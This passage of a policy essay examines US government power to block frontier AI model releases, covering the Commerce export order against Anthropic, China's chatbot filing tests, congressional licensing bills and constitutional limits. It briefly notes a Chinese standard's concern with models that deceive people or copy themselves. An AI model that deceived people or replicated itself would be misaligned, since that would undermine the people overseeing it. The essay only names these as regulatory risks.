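Commerce lifted the requirement a week after Legion sued, and no court seems to have ruled on the order. The government could argue that there is nothing left to decide. Legion could answer that Lutnick expressly reserved the right to adjust the controls, so he might impose them again.

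The outcome would have been uncertain even if a court had ruled quickly. The 2018 Act exempts most export control decisions from the statute under which courts ordinarily review federal agencies, so a challenger has to show that officials clearly exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. Judges also tend to defer to the government on national security. A lab with a good legal argument could therefore lose a month of sales while challenging the order.

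### Before release, and during training

Commerce can issue an export control order before a model launches. If Ines told Commerce about Tarn's score of 27 on the third day, officials could send a letter that afternoon. The legal basis might be stronger than in Anthropic's case, because the export regulations have a separate section on biological and chemical weapons that also allows "is informed" letters and applies worldwide. Tarn would then have to exclude foreigners from the launch in ten days, and would probably have to delay it if it couldn't identify them.

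The government can also influence a launch without a formal order. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that it asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Few companies would have treated that request as optional after the order against Anthropic. OpenAI released the model to a short list of government-approved partners on 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, and said that such reviews were not sustainable.

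Training in the United States is much harder to stop. Suppose Tarn is halfway through its 106-day run and a third of its engineers are foreigners on temporary visas. Commerce has its strongest legal case for barring those engineers from the weights. It could also require a licence to send the weights to a data centre abroad. But the remaining engineers could finish the run, and export law gives Commerce no obvious way to stop American citizens from training a model in the United States for their own use.

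On paper, the power doesn't cover purely domestic use either. Americans lost Fable 5 because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreign users. Dean Ball, a former White House official, predicted that users would have to prove their citizenship (quoted in AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026)). If labs build such checks, the next order will cut off foreigners and leave the model on sale to everyone else. An American planning an attack with Tarn's model could then keep using it. Commerce's power to shut down a whole model may last only as long as labs can't tell which customers are foreign.

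The power is also weak against published weights, because the regulations exempt software that is already widely available. Commerce would therefore have to act before the weights are published.

Other emergency powers fit even less well. The Harvard essay discusses the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which the Treasury uses for sanctions and which already supports bans on supplying some cloud services to Russia. But the Act exempts informational materials, and the Treasury has no close equivalent of the "is informed" letter. A separate order on foreign threats to communications technology was designed for imports. The Pentagon had already put Anthropic on a supply chain blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. That designation threatened Anthropic's government business but didn't take a model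 off the market.

### A testing framework nobody can read

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by their early-August deadline. The White House then decided not to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Officials showed companies the final version at a meeting on 4 August, but Mills reports that they didn't let anyone scan or photograph it, so the companies are largely working from memory. The tests and thresholds are classified, but the framework itself is not (The Next Web). It was still unpublished in September.

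Everything known about the framework comes from leaks. It covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, but Mills found no clear definition of "state-of-the-art". The framework excludes open models, which is strange because early testing matters most for models that nobody can withdraw after release. It also has no process for publicly reporting incidents that occur before release.

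There are good reasons to keep the tests secret, since labs could otherwise train their models to pass and a foreign government could learn which attacks worry American officials most. Those reasons don't apply to who must be told about a model, how long a review lasts or how a company can contest the result. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Fortune (2026)). Firms that officials haven't briefed may also decline to take part because they don't know what they would be agreeing to.

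The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part or if the review is too short to find the risks. On participation, Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they don't follow the executive order's process. This makes the framework less voluntary than it looks. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called it a "de facto licensing regime" in comments to Semafor.

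The accord that technology leaders signed at the White House in late September is voluntary too, and it gives officials no new power to stop a release. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, committed to independent audits and stronger internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

### A needed power without clear limits

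There is a case for some such power even if Lutnick used it badly. If a jailbreak turned a public model into a cyber weapon, every day the model stayed online would give attackers more time. The evidence might be classified, and the developer might disagree about the danger while earning money from the model. An authority that had to publish a draft rule or wait for a trial would act too late. Even Anthropic, in its statement on the night of the order, supported giving the government "the ability to block unsafe deployments", provided the process was statutory, transparent and fair.

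Critics mainly object that little constrains the official who holds the power. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in October 2026 that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the administration increasingly makes policy through private letters to individual companies.

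Several facts about the June case support the critics. Someone close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before release and approved its deployment. Three days after the launch, the government effectively banned it. Officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. These facts don't prove that officials acted out of revenge, and Amazon's report gave them a genuine reason to look again. But Lutnick published no standard for checking his decision, so it is hard to tell whether the order was honest or vindictive.

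A statute could fix much of this while still letting an official stop a model at once. It could require written reasons within days and a hearing soon afterwards, and make the order expire on a set date unless a judge extends it. Europe's urgent data protection bans and the Federal Trade Commission's temporary orders lapse unless the authority takes a further step in time, but Lutnick's licence requirement ran "until further notice". Several bills before Congress would create a statutory power to block models. Until one passes, the main option for a company in Anthropic's position is to negotiate with the official who sent the letter.

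## Approval before release in China and in bills before Congress

No law required Anthropic to get permission before it launched Fable 5, so the Commerce Department had to find a power to use against the model three days later. Under prior approval, a developer can't release a model until an authority agrees. China has had such a rule for public chatbots since 2023. Several bills in Congress would create one for frontier models, or at least let the government block a release, but none had become law by early December 2026.

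### What an approval rule has to settle

An approval rule can be strict or have almost no effect, depending on what triggers the need for permission, what test the model has to pass, how long the authority has to decide, who has to prove what, and what happens if the authority doesn't answer.

How early a rule applies depends on what triggers it. A lab knows before training starts how much computing power it plans to use, so a rule with a compute threshold can require permission for the training run itself. A rule triggered by dangerous capabilities can apply only once there is a model to test.

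The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose scientists look at Tarn's score of 27 and think there is a 70% chance that its safeguards will hold. The 30% chance that they fail is probably enough to stop the launch if Tarn has to show that the model is safe, but probably not if the government has to show that it is dangerous.

US drug law treats a regulator's silence in two ways. A company that wants to test a new drug on people applies to the Food and Drug Administration and may begin 30 days later unless the agency objects. A company that wants to sell the drug has to wait for approval, however long that takes. If the agency is short of staff, the first rule lets trials start without proper review, and the second keeps good drugs off the market.

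### China's test for public chatbots

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023, cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilize people, as almost any general-purpose chatbot could, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file the algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator.

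Chinese officials have treated the filing for large public models as permission to launch, although the word "filing" suggests that the provider only has to send in a form. The provider applies through the provincial office, which reviews the documents and tests the model before the national regulator decides. The provider normally waits for a filing number before launching the model to the public. The older rules on algorithms allow filing within ten working days after launch.

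A technical document from February 2024 tells providers what to check. It lists 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values" and going on to discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of other people's rights. The main tests have numerical pass marks:

| Test | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers to questions covering the 31 risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90% |
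| Refusals of questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% |
| Refusals of questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% |

A model can therefore give up to 100 unacceptable answers in the first test and still pass. The third test stops a provider from passing the second with a chatbot that refuses everything. Providers must also check samples of their training data. A national standard replaced the document in November 2025 and kept much the same approach.

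The algorithm rules give officials 30 working days once they have a complete application, but the whole process often takes longer. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that the company's model had failed the first time, for unclear reasons, and that passing took months. A provider that hears nothing has to keep waiting, and officials can order it to suspend the service if it launches anyway.

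China's regulator counted 302 filed services by the end of 2024, including 238 filed that year, or roughly one every working day. A government can therefore run an approval system for many AI products. It would be harder to test models at that rate for whether they could help someone make biological weapons, because each evaluation needs scarce specialists and can take weeks, whereas officials can largely reuse the same questions for each chatbot.

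The 2024 document also tells providers to watch for models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but it sets no pass mark for any of these risks. If a Chinese lab had trained Tarn's model, the model would not have failed on its score of 27 alone.

The measures also exclude companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A lab can therefore train a model of any size and use it internally without a filing number. Because the measures regulate services, they are poorly suited to regulating published model weights.

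### Who has to make the case in the American bills

According to CSIS, OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, before the federal government turned against regulation. A bill in the previous U.S. Congress would have set up an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and rented computing power. The bill did not pass, but the incidents of 2026 revived discussion of licensing.

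*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three most serious proposals as of 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the only one of the three with a full licensing system. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent verification organizations would test it. Schiff introduced the bill on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. In September he had called for "truly independent monitors" inside the companies (Schiff 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

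The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican. It would put government evaluators inside the labs to test models before release and before internal use. The models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act relies on outside verifiers and has no binding federal safety standards. According to the Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the July version would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. Trahan revised the bill in November.

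Anthropic's written proposals on government power to block AI models became more cautious during the year. On 10 June it published a framework calling for governments to have legal authority to block dangerous releases, with fines tied to global revenue (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). Two days later, Anthropic's own models went offline because of the Commerce Department's letter. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already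 before Congress.

Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release, but it would not give the government a veto. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* notes that developers would not need approval and that the government could not make them fix anything.

| Rule or proposal | What triggers it | Test | Who has to make the case | If officials do nothing |
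|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's filing rule | Launch of a public service | Mostly content and training data | Developer | The launch waits |
| MONITOR Act | Release of an advanced model | Approval, with independent verification | Developer | The launch waits |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Release or internal use | Government safety standards | Developer must meet them | A model that meets them can probably go ahead |
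| FRONTIER Act, July emergency power | A danger at any stage | Imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | The developer goes ahead |
| Anthropic's draft | The government goes to court | Imminent catastrophic risk | Government | The developer goes ahead |
| Secure AI Act | 21 days before release | None | Nobody | The developer goes ahead after 21 days |

Senate leaders John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were discussing another bill that would require companies to design models to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block unsafe releases, according to a September Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Companies could challenge a block in federal court. The senators had published no text, and the main dispute was over who would run the tests. A narrower House bill from July would let the Department of Homeland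 Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).

### How dangerous, and for how long

A blocking power limited to "imminent catastrophic risk" could be broad or almost useless, depending on how "imminent" is interpreted. The July FRONTIER Act defines the phrase as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material one. Under a literal reading, a risk can be present today even if the attack is years away, so the Secretary could act on most serious test results. A developer would answer that "imminent" must add a further requirement, and a judge might well agree. If Anthropic's draft used the word in its ordinary sense, the government would need evidence that a disaster was about to happen, which a test score can't provide.

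The July bill uses a different test for routine assessments by outside verifiers. A developer's precautions have to be good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Weighing benefits against risk is the right basis for a test, but an enthusiastic lab could claim almost unlimited benefits for a model that might cure diseases.

Under the July bill, a provisional order would lapse after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it. If Tarn's outside laboratory needed two months, a provisional order would lapse before the laboratory finished, so the Secretary would also need a final order.

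The penalty for breaking an order would be up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violations would be crimes. Breaking an order for one day could cost Tarn as much as half a month's sales of the model.

The bill would also make this procedure the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would rule out some orders like the one against Anthropic, though Commerce could argue that a letter about foreign military intelligence was issued on other grounds.

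The deadline matters even more under a licensing law such as the MONITOR Act, because an official could stop a launch by leaving the application undecided instead of issuing an order that a court could review.

### Which bills reach training

The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, but not before training. A developer could finish training a model and use it internally while waiting for approval. The Secure AI Act likewise concerns models about to go on the market.

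The July FRONTIER Act would apply to development and internal use only in an emergency. A developer could start any training run, and the Secretary could halt it only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Besides providing for tests of models before internal use, it would let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) make companies "specify ... and adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into development, such as computing power. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The company would specify the bounds, though, so their effect would depend largely on whether CAISI could reject loose ones.

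Defining the regulated activity would be difficult too. Lorica (2026), who is generally cautious about new regulation, asks in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* whether a lab would be engaging in recursive self-improvement if it used a coding agent to improve its training software, or if the agent also ran experiments and picked the best results. A limit on computing power avoids that question because officials can count chips, but it does less to limit capabilities when training methods are improving quickly.

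Senator Bernie Sanders wants to skip these distinctions and immediately pause the development of more powerful AI.

The SAFE AI Act's biggest weakness is that most of its measures would start 18 months after enactment, though the Secretary's emergency power would begin almost at once. If the bill became law in March 2027, routine testing would begin in September 2028. At the rate labs released models in 2026, several generations would come out before testing began.

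*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and passing a bill by then would be quick for Congress. Any bill that hasn't passed will die, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, which Democrats will control.

### Tarn under the strictest and the weakest bill

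Suppose the SAFE AI Act is fully in force and covers Tarn, and that CAISI has accepted a bound under which no lab may train a model with more than three times the computing power used for its previous one. Tarn's last model took 2 × 10^25 operations, so its limit is now 6 × 10^25. The planned run of 1.1 × 10^26 would pass that limit on day 58 of 106, so Tarn would have to plan a smaller run or ask for a looser bound.

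Suppose CAISI agrees to the looser bound and Tarn finishes the run. Government evaluators work in the building, so they see the score of 27 when Ines records it. If the federal standard requires confirmed safeguards above a score of 20, Tarn can't sell the model or let its engineers use it for ordinary work until the safeguards are confirmed. Tarn's founder could raise the limit in the company's own framework, but not the federal one. Tarn has to wait about two months for the laboratory before launching, or longer if the safeguards fail.

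During the first 18 months, Tarn would face only the emergency power. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs says that power is for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). No resident evaluators would be in place yet, so the Secretary would probably hear about the score only if Ines called.

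Anthropic's draft is the weakest of the proposals that would let the government block a model. Ines calls the government on the third day, a week before the launch. The government's lawyers have to find an expert, get to court and prove an imminent catastrophic risk. The expert says there is perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance of a major attack in the model's first year, and nobody knows of a terrorist who plans to use the model. A judge would probably refuse to issue an order blocking the model, and Tarn would launch on the tenth day.

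The Secure AI Act might delay Tarn for longer, although it contains no veto. If Tarn hadn't yet given the National Security Agency access, it would have to do so and then wait 21 days. That wait could be more useful than a veto that officials have no time to use, because the agency, though unable to reject the model, would have time to alert the Commerce Department, which could use its export powers.

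Only some of the July FRONTIER Act's provisions would apply to Tarn. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an outside verifier, who must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. Tarn wouldn't have a verifier, but the Secretary could still issue an emergency order against it, again if Ines called.

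### Harm that nobody can undo

Supporters of approval point out that some harms can't be reversed. A regulator can't recall published weights or undo an epidemic, but if it wrongly delays a safe model by two months, it can correct the mistake by allowing the release.

If the laboratory's work halved the 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack, the delay would prevent 50 of the 100 expected deaths and cost Tarn up to $40 million in sales, or $800,000 per death prevented. The US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at about $13 million when assessing safety rules. By that standard, the delay would be worthwhile even if customers lost ten times as much as Tarn.

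The answer depends on the estimated chance of an attack. If that chance were 1 in 100,000, the same delay would prevent an expected half a death, at a cost of $80 million per death prevented. Nobody can measure such probabilities well, so the official who picks the estimate largely decides the case. This is a good reason to require approval only for models that have shown a dangerous capability in tests, and to let the rest through quickly.

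The other main argument for requiring every lab to get approval is that it greatly reduces what a cautious lab loses by finishing its tests before release. A lab that waits alone loses customers to one that doesn't.

An American law wouldn't bind foreign labs, however, and China's filing rule doesn't make Chinese labs wait for tests of dangerous capabilities. This objection is stronger for longer delays. A two-month check before a product launch would reduce American labs' lead only a little, particularly if they could keep training. A strict limit on the growth of capabilities could reduce it much more, so that limit would work far better with an international agreement.

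### Delay and the shortage of experts

Delays would also keep models from people who need them, including security teams that use frontier models to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. But approval doesn't have to be slow. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch. The limited preview requested by the government had then lasted 12 days. Despite his doubts, Lorica calls short delays to finish safety tests "a reasonable compromise".

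Whether reviews stay short depends largely on staffing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that an approval requirement is only as effective as CAISI's capacity allows. A LessWrong forum post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, lists the work the July bill would give the new regulator, including licensing verifiers, reviewing incident reports and advising on emergency orders. Three sets of rules would be due within 180 days.

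Governments will struggle to match the labs' salaries. But there are only about five frontier labs, so the Institute for Security and Technology thinks government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private testing industry from scratch. An approval rule can also make the developer produce the evidence, and judging a biosecurity study takes less expertise than designing and running one.

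Private verifiers would ease the hiring problem, but they might go easy on labs to win their business. Lorica compares them to the credit rating agencies that gave top grades to bad mortgage securities before the financial crisis and were paid by the banks selling them. He prefers the model of Underwriters Laboratories, a product testing organization with its own standards. The July FRONTIER Act tries to limit this risk by licensing verifiers, which Anthropic's draft would not do. A regulator could go further by assigning a verifier to each lab, so that labs couldn't choose a lenient one.

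### Political misuse and early access

An official who can refuse a licence can use that power to punish a company for criticizing the government, or to demand changes to what its chatbot says about politics. China's test shows how easily an approval system can include political content. In the United States, the worry became more concrete after the order against Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. In August, senators asked the administration what process and standards it used to decide that a model needed restrictions (Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026)).

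Even without a statute, companies face the government's power to stop a release, and they have fewer protections against it. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the GPT-5.6 review already amounts to government approval of releases. The July FRONTIER Act would require written reasons, expiry dates, a hearing and reports to Congress. Those protections work well against a bad order, but they would do little if an official failed to answer a licence application.

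A licensing law could deal with this by making the effect of a regulator's silence depend on the model's test results. If the model passed and the regulator hadn't replied within, say, 30 days, the developer could release it. If the model failed and the regulator hadn't replied, the developer would have to fix the problem or win a quick hearing before releasing it. Officials could then no longer block a safe model by ignoring it, and a developer couldn't release a dangerous one just because the regulator was short of staff.

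Approval can also concentrate access to the best models. The partners in a limited preview like GPT-5.6's get a head start on their competitors, and a company with political connections in Washington may find it easier to become a partner. Publishing the criteria for early access and setting a fixed end date for the preview would help.

A lab has access to its model before anyone else. If officials held back Tarn's model under a law that covered only release, Tarn's founder could spend those months using it to design the next one, while customers, rivals and outside researchers had nothing comparable. This is a strong reason to test models before extensive internal use, as the SAFE AI Act would, even though it gives the government more access to the lab.

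## Constitutional limits and federal preemption in the United States

Anthropic obeyed the Commerce Department in June 2026, so no judge had to decide whether the government could lawfully order a company to take a model offline. A lab that refused such an order would probably argue that releasing a model is a form of speech. If the order came from a state, the lab could also argue that states may not regulate business beyond their borders, or that federal law overrides state law.

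### Orders that forbid speech in advance

A prior restraint is a government order that forbids speech before it happens. US courts presume that such orders violate the First Amendment. They are more willing to allow punishment after publication, because a judge can then examine the speech and any harm it caused. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop the New York Times from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say disclosure would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country.

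*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes a rare case in which a court blocked publication in advance. In 1979 a federal judge barred the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article that supposedly explained how to build a hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court ruled on it.

If Stewart's test applied to Tarn's launch, a stop order would almost certainly fail, because the test requires that harm would "surely" result and the chance of a major attack is only 1 in 1,000.

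Licensing rules face an easier test. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court said the censor must decide quickly, go to court and prove that the film is unprotected. Courts also require clear standards for granting or refusing a licence. Mark and Scher think a licensing system for AI models could meet these conditions.

The MONITOR Act might have difficulty satisfying *Freedman* because it requires the developer to justify a release and delays the launch while officials decide. Anthropic's draft bill fits *Freedman* much better because it requires the government to persuade a judge, but that requirement also means the bill would seldom stop anything. If releasing a model is speech, courts are most likely to strike down an approval rule because of the features that make it effective.

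Private plaintiffs may test the question first. In November 2026, advocacy groups sued leading AI companies to freeze their models (Scripps News, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze models, warning of 'catastrophic' risks*, 2026). If a judge granted that request, the injunction would block future releases, and the companies would surely call it a prior restraint.

### Encryption code and model weights

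The argument that weights are speech comes from the 1990s, when the US government controlled encryption software as if it were a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and sued when the State Department refused him the licence he needed to share it.

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for Bernstein in 1999, holding that cryptographers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, to express scientific ideas. It expressly didn't decide whether object code, the form that a computer runs, is speech. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government let Bernstein post his code before a new ruling. Other courts still adopted much of the reasoning. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code.

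The digital rights group CDT (2024) told the Commerce Department that the First Amendment may limit what the government can do about openly published models. Rozenshtein (2024) disagrees in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. He argues that weights are more like object code than source code because they mainly tell a machine what to do. An engineer can read a few lines of Python and see what they do, but nobody can read billions of numbers that way.

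He also answers the claim that weights must be speech because they convey information about themselves. Legal scholar Orin Kerr pointed out that handing someone a padlock is an excellent way to explain how it works. Robbing a bank would also show people how to rob one. If conveying such information were enough, almost any act would count as speech.

Rozenshtein has the better argument about weights, but it helps the government less than it seems to. He accepts that limiting weights could violate users' rights if it kept them from using a model, just as the government couldn't ban a video game merely because its object code isn't speech. Tarn's customers never receive the weights. An order to shut down Tarn's servers would cut them off from the model's answers, which raises the harder question of whether those answers are speech.

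### When a chatbot answers

The best-known ruling came in May 2025, in a mother's lawsuit against the chatbot company Character Technologies over her son's suicide. Judge Anne Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech", according to Courthouse News. But Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* notes that she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech, and left open whether the chatbot's output is speech. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the order.

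The technology policy think tank TechFreedom says in *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) that the judge reached her conclusion "in the teeth of law and logic". The law professor Salib (2024) argues that model outputs aren't protected speech, largely because developers neither know nor intend what a model will output to a particular user.

The strongest argument for protecting AI output is the listener's right to receive it. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda. A student who asks a chatbot about the Vietnam War has much the same interest in the answer. Courts also protect people who use AI to express their own views. In September 2026, a federal judge ruled for a political action committee, finding that a state law on AI deepfakes in elections violated the First Amendment (Hansen, *Federal judge says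 AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*).

The government's best reply is that it wants to regulate what a model does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court agreed that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech, but upheld an injunction against distributing it because the order targeted what the program did. In *Vartuli* (2000), the same court declined to protect trading software whose instructions customers were supposed to follow automatically. An AI agent that breaks into a company's servers is even further from ordinary speech, since it may act without anyone reading its output.

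An order based on Tarn's score of 27 is a harder case because it depends on what the model's answers say. A court might then apply strict scrutiny, which requires a restriction to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws meet that standard.

Mark and Scher think this restriction could survive a First Amendment challenge. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government forbid training terrorist groups in peaceful dispute resolution, without proof that the groups were planning an imminent attack on the United States. A rule that covered only help with mass-casualty weapons, and ended once the safeguards worked, would have a decent chance of being upheld, but a test like China's, which marks models down for their political answers, would have almost no chance.

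### A licence needs Congress

A federal approval system would also need a new statute. Mark and Scher find that no existing agency has authority to regulate frontier models in general, and that courts would require clear permission from Congress for a rule of such economic importance. They also doubt that a president could use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for securing supplies in an emergency, for this. Under that law, the government can make a company fill government orders first, which is very different from forbidding it to sell a model. Commerce's export letter was based on a statute, but that statute covers foreigners' access.

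### Can a state make a lab publish its safety framework?

SB 53 and the RAISE Act contain no prior restraint. They do require labs to publish things, and the First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, set out three standards that a court might apply:

| Standard | When it applies | What the state must show |
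|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* | Factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commerce | A reasonable link to a substantial interest, without undue burden |
| *Central Hudson* | Other commercial speech | A direct benefit, and no more disclosure than necessary |
| Strict scrutiny | Most other compelled speech | A compelling interest and narrow tailoring |

California lost under the strictest of these in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). A state law, AB 587, required large social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. California called this simple transparency. In September 2024 the Ninth Circuit reversed a lower court that had refused to block the law. Goldman's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* reports that the judges held that a company's view of what counts as misinformation doesn't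 become commercial speech just because it appears in a policy document.

The judges suggested narrower rules California could have used, such as asking whether a company moderated certain categories without making it define them, or requiring a sample of removed posts (MediaPost's *Court Sides With Musk, Says California Can't Force X To Disclose Content*). The two sides later agreed to a permanent injunction against the disputed parts of the law, according to the American Enterprise Institute.

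SB 53 has a similar weakness because it defines catastrophic risk and requires large developers to explain how they assess it, even if they consider the whole idea exaggerated. The Ninth Circuit blocked another California law that made online services report on risks to children, because it required businesses "to opine on and mitigate" those risks.

But a safety framework describes the company's own product, whereas AB 587 concerned other people's political posts. SB 53 also lets the lab choose its thresholds and doesn't require it to say that its model is dangerous. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit upheld a rule requiring shops to warn customers about radiation from mobile phones, although scientists disagreed about the danger. In later cases on cancer warnings, courts were less willing to accept warnings when the science was in doubt.

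The best guide will probably be xAI's challenge to AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law. He treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people compare models, but he applied *Central Hudson* and saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, filed a brief there in July supporting transparency (Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026)).

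If a court struck down SB 53's publication duty, it would weaken California's best route to an injunction against Tarn. That route depends on the duty to follow a framework, and violations would be much harder to detect if the lab had published nothing. The duty to send incident reports to the state would probably be safer from a similar challenge, because those reports mostly concern events and remain confidential.

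### California pork and out-of-state labs

The Constitution gives Congress power to regulate commerce between the states. Courts infer from this that states may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or excessively burden interstate trade, a rule known as the dormant commerce clause.

*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) made that rule easier for states to satisfy. California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of pigs kept in very small pens, wherever the farm was. Nearly all the pork that Californians eat comes from other states, so the producers argued that California was regulating farms there. The Supreme Court ruled against them five to four. All nine justices rejected the idea that large effects outside the state automatically make a law invalid, though most still thought a court could strike down a law if its burdens clearly outweighed its local benefits.

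As with the pork in *Ross*, a state can set conditions for selling an AI model to local customers, even if the lab then changes the model for everyone. The state has a weaker legal case for regulating a deal with no local connection. In *Ross*, the Court distinguished an older case in which Illinois had tried to control share sales between people outside the state.

That distinction probably explains why the RAISE Act covers only models with a link to New York. If a Texas lab trained a model in Texas and sold it only there, New York's law wouldn't apply, so the lab would have nothing to challenge. SB 53 has no such limit, so the same lab could argue that California was regulating business entirely outside its borders. A court could avoid the problem by reading a limit into SB 53.

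California has a stronger legal basis than other states for stopping a launch by a lab based there. A New York judge could clearly keep Tarn's model from New Yorkers, but would have less certain authority to forbid its sale in Texas. Tarn trains its model and decides on its launch in California, so a California judge would have a stronger basis for ordering it not to launch at all. California's November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI also concerns what a home-state lab did before release. According to *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), by the California Attorney General's Office, OpenAI endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards.

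### What Trump's order can do to state laws

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which aims to replace varied state AI laws with one light national policy. Under the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), federal agencies have several jobs:

- The Justice Department must set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws.
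- The Commerce Department must list "onerous" state laws and restrict some broadband grants to the states that have them.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules.
- The FTC must explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs.
- White House advisers must draft a bill for Congress that would preempt conflicting state laws.

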